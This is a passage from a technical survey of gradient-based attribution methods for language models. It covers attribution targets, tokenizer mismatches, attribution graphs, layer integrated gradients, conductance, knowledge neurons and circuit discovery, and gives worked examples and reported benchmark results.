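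Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods to DistilBERT and found that the methods agreed more on phrases than on tokens, but most of the extra agreement seems to come from larger units overlapping more often by chance. On a scale from 0.5 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the average was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, which gave averages of about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The real methods exceed this baseline by about 0.03 for either unit. Random selections scored lower, at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, but they are less comparable because they contained four tokens per text, while the rule behind the other figures selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, depending on the method.

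### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Token scores from two models can't be compared directly if one model's tokenizer keeps "greasiest" as a single token and the other's splits it into four. The simplest solution is to use the tokens' character positions to find the smallest stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share, usually words, and add up the scores within each. Summing is right here because averaging would make the same total four times smaller in the second model. Ranks or shares of the total are safer to compare than raw sums, because the two models' logits can be on different scales.

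Erasure tests should also remove whole words, and the same number for each model. Removing the top 20% of tokens can delete a whole word for one model and leave "gr" and "siest" behind for another.

It is unclear how much splitting words into many subwords harms the scores. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models by measuring how often an explanation's top tokens preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. GPT-2's tokenizer splits Hindi much more finely than French, with expansion factors of 8.1 and 1.8, yet GPT-2's attention scores beat random tokens 65% of the time in Hindi and only 16% in French. The paper suggests that splitting a word dilutes its scores, as one factor among several, but its results don't isolate that effect because the texts also differed between languages. When French translations of English reviews were used instead, the French figure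 rose from 16% to 38%.

How the tokenizer splits the output word matters too. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares several models on the next word of a story and, when a tokenizer splits that word, explains only its first piece. For Llama 2 and Phi-2, it sometimes uses the second piece because the first is an empty string. A first piece such as "sp" could also begin "special" or "sport", so its score may be little help in explaining why the model predicted "spending". The log-probability of the whole word, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, is easier to compare across models.

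## Which output should be explained when a model generates text?

A classifier gives one label for a whole text, but a language model can generate an answer hundreds of tokens long, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A gradient method can explain only one number at a time, so the user has to choose which number to explain, called the attribution target. Different targets can give different rankings of the input tokens for the same model, prompt and method.

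### The logit, probability and log-probability of one token

Let $a$ be the token the model produced, $z_a$ its logit and $p_a$ its probability, and let $v$ be any other token. The table shows how three common targets respond to small changes in the logits.

| Target | Slope for $z_a$ | Slope for $z_v$ | Slope for $z_a$ when $p_a = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, $z_a$ | $1$ | $0$ | 1 |
| Probability, $p_a$ | $p_a(1-p_a)$ | $-p_a p_v$ | 0.0099 |
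| Log-probability, $\log p_a$ | $1-p_a$ | $-p_v$ | 0.01 |

When the model is nearly certain, raising the logit barely increases the probability, so the last two slopes are about a hundredth of the first. But at any one input, the gradient of the probability is $p_a$ times the gradient of the log-probability at every token position, so a method that uses a single gradient ranks the tokens identically under both targets.

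The logit can rank the input tokens differently from the log-probability because it ignores the other candidate output tokens. Suppose a word in the prompt raises every logit by 2. The probabilities don't change, so the word's effect on the log-probability is 0, but its effect on the logit is 2. Similarly, adding one fixed vector to every row of the output matrix $W$ shifts all the logits equally, so the model gives every text the same probability as before, but its logit attributions can change.

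The log-probability compares the token with its rivals. In terms of the final vector $y$ and the rows $w_v$ of $W$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial y} = (1-p_a)\,w_a - \sum_{v\neq a} p_v w_v.$$

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the same expression with the opposite sign and describes the $w_a$ term as dominant. But the rivals' weights in the sum also add up to $1-p_a$, so the $w_a$ term dominates only if the rivals' rows largely cancel. If the model is choosing between just two tokens, the gradient points along the difference between their rows. Users can also pick the rival by using the difference between two tokens' logits as the target, for example to explain why the model ranked "Paris" above "Berlin".

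With IG, even the probability and the log-probability can rank tokens differently, because attributing the probability weights each step by $p_a$, which changes along the path. Suppose a path has two steps. At the first, $p_a$ is 0.01 and two prompt tokens contribute 3 and 1 to the log-probability. At the second, $p_a$ is 0.9 and they contribute 1 and 2. The first token then has the larger attribution for the log-probability (4 versus 3) but the smaller one for the probability (0.93 versus 1.81).

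*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured such disagreements on OLMoE-1B-7B, using IG with a zero baseline to explain short answers to 120 factual questions.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

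Some of this disagreement may come from calculation error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, and its choice of subnetworks can change abruptly as the embeddings move along the path. Even with 200 steps, the IG scores typically differed from their required total by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen held the choice of subnetworks fixed. Nguyen doesn't report how much the rankings change when only the number of steps changes, so the effect of the target alone is uncertain.

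Software often determines which output is explained. According to Captum's documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*, the library's gradient class for language models explains log-probabilities. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* used logits for its gradient methods and probabilities for erasure, so the gradient and erasure scores may differ partly because they explain different outputs.

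### Explaining the whole distribution or the model's confidence

A translator can often choose between several good wordings, and the logit of the chosen word explains only one of them. Liu and colleagues designed Jacobian Scopes to explain other features of a prediction too. Each scope takes a direction $v$ in the space of the final vector $y$, uses $v \cdot y$ as the target, and scores a token by the length of the gradient at its embedding:

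$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial (v \cdot y)}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert .$$

| Scope | Direction $v$ | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the target token's row of $W$ | the logit of one token |
| Fisher | the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the probabilities most | the whole distribution |
| Temperature | $y$ divided by its own length | the model's confidence |

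Semantic Scope is the plain gradient length from earlier sections. The other two need no target token.

A more obvious way to explain the whole distribution would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

Let $p$ be the original prediction and $q$ the prediction after a small change to an embedding. The divergence is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at the unchanged input, and its gradient there is zero. Direct calculation gives the same result. At $q = p$ the derivative is $-\sum_v \partial q_v$, which is 0 because probabilities always add up to 1. Every token would therefore get a score of zero, however strongly it affects the prediction.

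The divergence still grows with the square of the change. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and one logit rises by 0.1, the divergence is 0.00125, and a rise half as large gives about a quarter of that. For a small change $\delta$ to the final vector,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its leading eigenvector $u_1$ is the direction that changes the distribution fastest, and Liu and colleagues use it as $v$. Computing $F$ needs only $W$ and the predicted probabilities, so the method still takes a single backward pass. In HETA, Pramanik and colleagues avoid the zero slope differently, by masking a token and measuring the resulting KL divergence, which is a finite change.

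If only two tokens $a$ and $b$ are in contention, $F$ equals $p_a p_b (w_a - w_b)(w_a - w_b)^{\top}$, and $u_1$ points along $w_a - w_b$. Fisher Scope then explains the choice between those two tokens without the user having to specify them. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ doesn't change the explanation. With more candidates, one direction captures only part of the sensitivity. On passages from LAMBADA, the first direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity and the first ten for about 65%, but scoring tokens with 256 directions instead of one only slightly improved the removal results described below.

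In one example, Llama 3.2 3B translated Dante's *Inferno*. Fisher Scope highlighted the Italian "mondo" for the word "world". Another phrase had no word-by-word equivalent, and the model gave several English wordings similar probabilities. For that phrase, Fisher Scope highlighted several source words together.

Temperature Scope attributes the length of $y$ to the inputs. The logits can be written as $z = \lVert y \rVert\, W\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is $y$ scaled to length 1, so a longer $y$ spreads the logits further apart and makes the prediction more certain. For example, doubling logits of 1 and 0 to 2 and 0 raises the first token's probability from 0.73 to 0.88. This target suits number sequences, where the model may spread its prediction over about 20 neighbouring numbers. Attributing the logit of "84" would show only which inputs favoured 84, while Temperature Scope shows which inputs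 made the spread narrow or wide. When Llama continued a chaotic but patterned series, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. With a random walk, they fell mostly on recent values.

However, the length of $y$ is an incomplete measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues take $y$ after the final normalisation layer, which gives the vector a standard size and then multiplies its dimensions by unequal learned weights. If those weights were all equal, the length would be practically constant and every token would score about zero. The model can also become more certain because $y$ changes direction, which its length does not measure.

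### How the scopes did when tokens were removed

In the removal test on LAMBADA and German translation described earlier, a more negative score means that zeroing the top-ranked tokens lowered the correct next token's log-probability more. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 passages from each dataset.

| Model | Dataset | IG | Gradient times input | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
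| Llama 3.2 1B | LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.08 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.77 | −1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Gemma 3 1B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.67 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.39 | −1.29 |
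| Llama 3.2 3B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.15 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.81 | −1.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −1.20 | −0.99 |

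The better of the two new targets, Fisher and Temperature, significantly beat the better of IG and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and IG won on translation with Gemma 3 4B. Picking the better target in each setting somewhat favors the new targets, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both comparison methods in 11 settings. Most of the gains are modest, such as the improvement from −1.12 to −1.17 on LAMBADA with Llama 3.2 3B.

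IG used 20 gradients while the other methods used one, yet it beat gradient times input in only three settings, and in two of those by just 0.01. Both methods' scores were L2 norms over the embedding dimensions, so these results don't show how well signed sums would have performed.

IG's one clear win may depend on the test replacing tokens with zero vectors, which IG also used as its baseline. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead, IG scored −0.42 on translation with Gemma 3 4B and Temperature Scope scored −0.48. One of the scopes was best or tied for best in all 12 settings, although on Gemma 3 1B the methods were almost indistinguishable.

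In an appendix, Liu and colleagues blame IG's weakness on the attention sinks described earlier, which give the first tokens too much weight near the zero baseline. Their clearest example is from a point 1% of the way along the path, but IG's first step in the removal tests was at 5%, where the distortion may have been milder.

Targets that ignore the correct token do surprisingly well in a test that measures its log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also those that the likely predictions depend on most. Another possible explanation is the choice of comparison methods. Those that used the correct token all explained its logit, which leaves out competing tokens, rather than its log-probability. When two tokens are in contention, the gradient of the log-probability and the Fisher direction give the same ranking. The length of the log-probability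 gradient might therefore have matched Fisher Scope, but the study doesn't include it.

### One score for a whole answer

The usual target for an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of their log-probabilities,

$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(a_k \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}),$$

which is the log-probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, uses this sum to measure how much each input token contributed to an answer. The program feeds the model the prompt followed by the finished answer, reads off the probability of each answer token and takes one gradient of the total. The answer stays fixed throughout, so the scores explain why this answer was likely, not which answer the model would have given to a different prompt.

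Taking logarithms also avoids tiny numbers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

A single gradient of the answer's summed log-probability mostly explains the uncertain tokens. Suppose nine tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.5 for the last, more than five times the other nine combined. If the uncertain choice was between opening with "The" and opening with "In", the heatmap may show little about how the input affected the facts in the answer.

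*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns tracing outputs to training examples, describes the same effect and proposes the log-odds, $\log[p_a/(1-p_a)]$, as a remedy. Their slope with respect to the token's own logit is 1 at any probability. For a single token, log-odds and log-probability give the same gradient ranking, so the choice matters only when a target combines several tokens. Log-odds also give full weight to nearly automatic tokens, such as the second piece of a word. IG also reduces the problem because it includes slopes near the baseline, where confident tokens may be less probable.

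Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain an answer's log-probability without gradients. To score a position, they compare the answer's probability given the full prompt with its average probability over all possible tokens at that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token in that context. The score is the log of the ratio. This avoids choosing a baseline token, but makes the explanation depend partly on which replacements the model rates as likely.

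### How earlier output absorbs the prompt's credit

A matrix with a row for each output token and a column for each earlier token gives more detail than a single set of scores. The code in Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial returns scores for the whole answer and for each output token. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool that lets users mark the output tokens to explain. If the targets are log-probabilities and the scores are signed and computed along the same path, the rows for an answer sum exactly to the scores for its summed log-probability.

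The columns include tokens that the model generated itself, because each one becomes input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". IG assigns much of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. A reader might conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

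In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the absolute attribution, compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The other 36% went to the chat template, much of it to the first token in the text.

One remedy is to keep the earlier output fixed by using its real embeddings in the baseline too. The output then scores zero, and "black" scores highest in the translation example. With IG, this differs from hiding the output's scores, because the prompt tokens' scores are now computed along a path on which the output is always present. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original one. A single gradient involves no path, so hiding the output's scores is enough.

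Keeping the output fixed doesn't help much when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose the reasoning ends "so the total is 42", and the answer is "42". With that reasoning in the context, the log-probability of the answer might be −0.01 with the original question and −0.05 when the baseline replaces it. The whole question then gets a score of only 0.04, although the reasoning would never have reached 42 without it. A gradient can't recover this influence because the model's choice of each token is discrete, so a tiny change to the question leaves the written reasoning unchanged. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that existing tools tend to attribute the output to a model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input.

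### Attribution graphs

CAGE, a graph method that Walker and Ewetz introduced in December 2025, passes credit assigned to the reasoning back to the prompt. It treats the matrix as a network of links from earlier to later text. It first sets negative scores to zero and rescales each row to add up to 1. Then it follows every chain of links from the answer back to the prompt, multiplies the scores along each chain and adds up the products.

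Take a prompt with two sentences, one sentence of reasoning and an answer:

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Based on the answer's row alone, the second prompt sentence is three times as important as the first. The graph also divides the reasoning's 0.6 between the two prompt sentences. The first gets $0.1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.8 = 0.58$ and the second gets $0.3 + 0.6 \cdot 0.2 = 0.42$, which reverses the ranking. The prompt's scores add up to 1 because links only lead to earlier sentences and every generated sentence passes on all its credit.

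For the full matrix $A$, with rows of zeros for the prompt, the calculation is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

$A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers chains through one intermediate sentence, and so on. As printed, the paper's separate formula for a single output token includes only the first two terms, so the matrix formula is the one to implement.

Walker and Ewetz compared the graph with summing the answer's rows, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, questions that require several facts (MorehopQA), and copying facts from a list. In one test, they masked the top-ranked prompt sentences in turn and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability as it fell, where lower is better. The graph did better in all 120 comparisons across five base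 methods, which included masking one sentence at a time and IG with 20 steps from an end-of-text baseline. The table shows the areas for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Model | IG, rows | IG, graph | Masking, rows | Masking, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA | Llama 3 | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| MorehopQA | Qwen 3 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
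| Mathematics | Qwen 3 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

The graph improved IG, but in these four settings IG with the graph still did worse than masking without the graph, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. The quality of the links therefore matters at least as much as the tracing.

The other test, on the mathematics problems, measured coverage, or how many of the original question's sentences got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The graph scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. For masking on Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.191 to 0.442. For IG, it rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on Llama 3 3B but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models. Coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, and combining several rows tends to even out the scores, so part of the gain could come from smoothing. A comparison with artificially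 smoothed scores would have tested this.

Without clipping and rescaling, some values in the products exploded or changed sign from one link to the next. Walker and Ewetz say that relaxing either rule made the results consistently worse, but this isn't true of every method. For attention multiplied by IG on Qwen 3 8B, the area was 0.351 with both rules and 0.346 without rescaling. Clipping also removes any sentence that made the answer less likely. After rescaling, a sentence that barely depended on earlier text passes on as much credit as one that depended on it completely.

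A more basic problem with multiplying links is that influence doesn't always carry over from one link to the next. Suppose a prompt asks the model to solve a sum in French. The request for French strongly affects the wording of the reasoning, and the number in the reasoning strongly affects the answer. Multiplying these links wrongly attributes the number in the answer to the request for French. Scoring tokens instead of sentences would reduce this error, because the number could be scored separately from the words around it, but the matrix would be far larger.

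Later work also uses tracing. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to models that reason about images and aims to count both direct and indirect contributions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the links between reasoning steps from the log-probabilities of later output, without access to gradients. On four reasoning models and five datasets, its attributions were more faithful than those of the alternatives they tested.

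### Explaining the reasoning and the answer together

Tracing may be unnecessary if the target includes the reasoning. In the earlier example, the prompt had little effect on the final "42" but probably had a large effect on the first "42" in the reasoning, and a sum over the whole response includes both. But the sum also includes every other token, even those in abandoned attempts. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning lead to a five-token answer, the scores mostly explain the reasoning.

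*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this target. It runs the model twice with the same response, once with the real prompt and once with end-of-text tokens in place of the words to be explained. It then divides up the difference in log-probability, using a backward pass that replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For example, if two multiplied quantities rise from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, their product rises by 10. The method multiplies each quantity's change by the average of the other quantity, which gives $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ to the first and $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ to the second. Gradients taken at the final values would predict a rise of 14.

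The signed scores add up to the measured difference without IG's many steps. But because finite differences are passed from layer to layer, Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to DeepLIFT applies here too. The scores for a product of three numbers can depend on which pair the network multiplies first, as they can with AttnLRP's halving rule.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six methods on Qwen3-8B, including Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace, which traces credit back through the response in repeated steps. DeltaTrace had the lowest area under the deletion curve in 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. Six of the tasks involved finding values stored under named keys in the prompt. FlashTrace had the lowest area in the three with questions about several keys at once, and DeltaTrace had the lowest in the three with questions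 about several values of one key. In tasks that required finding sentences hidden among distractors, DeltaTrace's top tokens recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace's.

The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because the test inserts the same end-of-text tokens and uses the same target, the log-probability of the full response, as DeltaTrace does. The recovery test doesn't favor DeltaTrace in this way. Neither test shows how much of the improvement comes from the target and how much from the new backward pass, because the comparison leaves out IG with the same target and reference prompt.

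## What changes when attribution is computed at an internal layer?

Many people first encounter layer integrated gradients at the embedding layer, where it is the same as ordinary IG. Libraries offer it there because token IDs can't be interpolated. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, recommends embeddings for diagnosis codes for the same reason.

Captum runs the model on the baseline and on the real text, recording the chosen layer's output each time. It then runs ordinary IG between the two recorded outputs, with 50 steps by default, replacing the layer's output with each interpolated value. If the layer is the embedding table, the recorded outputs are the two sets of embeddings. The same code accepts deeper layers, but the scores then measure the contributions of that layer's activations instead of the token embeddings.

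### Layer IG and conductance

Let $h(x)$ be the activations of a hidden layer, meaning the numbers its units output for the input $x$, and let $G$ be the rest of the network, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. Layer IG draws its straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline and for the input:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h(x') + \alpha(h(x) - h(x'))\big)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha.$$

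Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which keeps the line in input space and measures how much of IG's attribution flows through each hidden unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This formula was slow to compute until Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it. Summed over $i$, the terms $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ give the rate at which unit $j$ changes as the input moves along its line, so

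$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Conductance is a path method at the hidden layer, where the path is the curve that the activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. To compute it, a program only has to multiply the gradient at each step by the unit's change since the previous step. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* refers to this shortcut for Captum's implementation.

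Both sets of scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ because both paths run from $h(x')$ to $h(x)$, but the scores can divide that total differently among the units. Suppose a single input $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and feeds two units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, and the output is $h_1 h_2$. Both units end at 1, but the second stays at 0 until $x$ reaches $1/2$.

| Method | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ | Total |
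|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Layer IG raises the two units together, although no input between 0 and 1 would make this network do so. Conductance gives the second unit more credit because that unit rises only when the first is already high. The methods agree if the activations move in a straight line, as they do at the embedding layer, or if $G$ is linear.

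Completeness also requires every path from input to output to pass through the layer, but skip connections in a transformer bypass many layers. If a user picks the output of a feed-forward block, Captum replaces that output but leaves the skip connection with the values from the real text. The exact scores then add up to the effect of replacing only that block's output. Captum's Delta compares their sum with the full $F(x) - F(x')$, so Delta can stay large however many steps the user adds. Conductance at such a layer likewise omits whatever the skip connection carries. Users can avoid the problem by choosing the vectors after the block's output has been added to the skip connection.

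Conductance has been tested mainly on image models. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores for groups of units, called filters, with the drop in the output when they switched off each filter alone. Over 100 images, the correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for a single gradient times the activation, although they point out that switching off filters one at a time favours gradient times activation. Conductance did better at finding filters that identify a class. Classifiers that used only the five best filters averaged 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance and a single gradient times the change from the baseline predicted the effect of resetting the most changed units almost equally well.

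### Why position 7 is no longer token 7

In a decoder-only model, each attention head adds to position 7 a weighted sum of vectors from positions 1 to 7. After one block, the vector at position 7 can depend on all seven tokens, and later blocks combine vectors that already contain information from multiple tokens.

Suppose two tokens have the single numbers 3 and 1 as embeddings. Attention adds the first number to the second position, so the next layer holds 3 and 4. The output is the number at the second position. With a baseline of zeros, IG at the embeddings gives 3 to the first token and 1 to the second, while layer IG one layer up gives 0 to the first position and 4 to the second. A heatmap that labels the 4 with the second token therefore attributes the first token's contribution to the second. At the last layer, the last position gets all the attribution for any prompt, because the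 model predicts the next token from the vector at that position alone.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that transformers retain each token's identity through the layers. But a vector can retain traces of one token even when most of its effect on the output comes from other tokens.

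Scores at deep positions can still show where the model holds the information it uses. If the credit is at "France" in layer 5 and at the last position in layer 20, the model has moved information from one position to the other between those layers. Restricting conductance's sum over $i$ to one token's coordinates gives that token's contribution to a unit's score. In the two-token example, the 4 at the second position splits into 3 from the first token and 1 from the second. Captum's *Layer Attribution* page directs users to a separate class, neuron conductance, for this breakdown.

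Position often doesn't matter in research on a model's components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sums each component's scores over all positions, so an attention head gets one score for the whole text.

Maka and colleagues instead took gradients at the attention weights to find heads that improve the translation of ambiguous words, such as pronouns, when they attend more to the clue in the context. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they ranked the heads by gradient and tested only the top ones by forcing them to give 99% of their attention to the clue. This took over 96% less computation than testing every head. They still ran this test, rather than relying on the gradients alone, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with attention.

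The results depended heavily on the choice of target. For EuroLLM 1.7B, average precision, which measures how well the ranking puts the helpful heads first, was 0.54 when the target compared the right word with wrong ones, but only 0.005 when the target was the log-probability of the right word alone.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known early use of IG inside a language model is the search by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, for the units that BERT uses to recall a fact. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a mask token, and scored the 3,072 neurons in the feed-forward part of each of its 12 blocks. For a neuron with the activation $\bar w$, the score is

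$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer. They used 20 steps, kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, and then kept only those that most phrasings of the same fact had in common.

Setting the remaining neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making either change to neurons that Dai and colleagues chose by activation alone changed the probability by less than 2%. Two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. The method therefore found neurons with a fairly specific effect, but a single gradient might have found them too, so these results don't show that integration was necessary. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact is partly due to the selection rule, which Dai and colleagues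 adjusted to keep between two and five.

The formula varies one neuron's activation and holds the others fixed. As with sequential IG, the exact score is therefore the effect of removing the one part that varies, which a single forward pass can measure. Following the formula literally for nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradients, but the search took 13.3 seconds per fact, so the program probably varied many neurons together. If it did, the scores are not the effects of single neurons.

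All the scores come from the masked position, where attention has already gathered information about "Ireland" and "capital". They show which neurons there help to produce "Dublin", not which word activated them. They also don't show that the fact is stored only in those neurons, since most of the probability remained without them. Later work has used conductance for a similar purpose. For example, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to the neurons of a search-ranking transformer.

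### IG over the connections of a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that can reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers find circuits by activation patching. They run the model on a prompt, replace one internal value with the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, and measure the change in the output. For "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted prompt might be "The key on the cabinet". GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so patching each one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value.

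Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced that gradient with an average along the line between the two prompts' embeddings. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, their method, EAP-IG, computes

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v},$$

where $L$ is a loss, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them. The line is in input space, as in conductance, but the method multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change. In the two-unit example this gives 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3/4, so completeness fails.

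The faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. Hanna and colleagues ran it on six tasks. When GPT-2 had to name the country a capital belongs to, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than single-gradient circuits of the same size. On subject–verb agreement, the single-gradient circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, because smaller ones lacked the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block. But on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon exceeded 0.8.

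Much of the gain may come from using both ends of the line rather than the points between them. Averaging two gradients, one on each prompt, worked about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. A more elaborate path hasn't helped in later work. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested EAP-GP, a variant designed to avoid saturation. On the task with two people, the area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG in a normally trained model.

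These methods also need a corrupted prompt that matches the original position by position (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), and few ordinary prompts have one.

### One head at a time or all together

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares two ways to run IG over attention heads. The first interpolates one head's activation at a time and holds the rest of the model's input fixed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 10 steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for a whole task. The second interpolates all the components at once, which takes 10 backward passes per prompt.

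Moving one head at a time and moving all heads together measure different effects, as sequential and ordinary IG do for words. If the output needs both of two heads, one-head IG attributes the whole drop to each head, while moving them together splits the drop between them. Zhang and Wang want the isolated effects, which exact one-head IG recovers. But one patched forward pass per head measures the same effects directly. For Llama that is 1,024 forward passes, so one-head IG takes more compute than the measurement it approximates.

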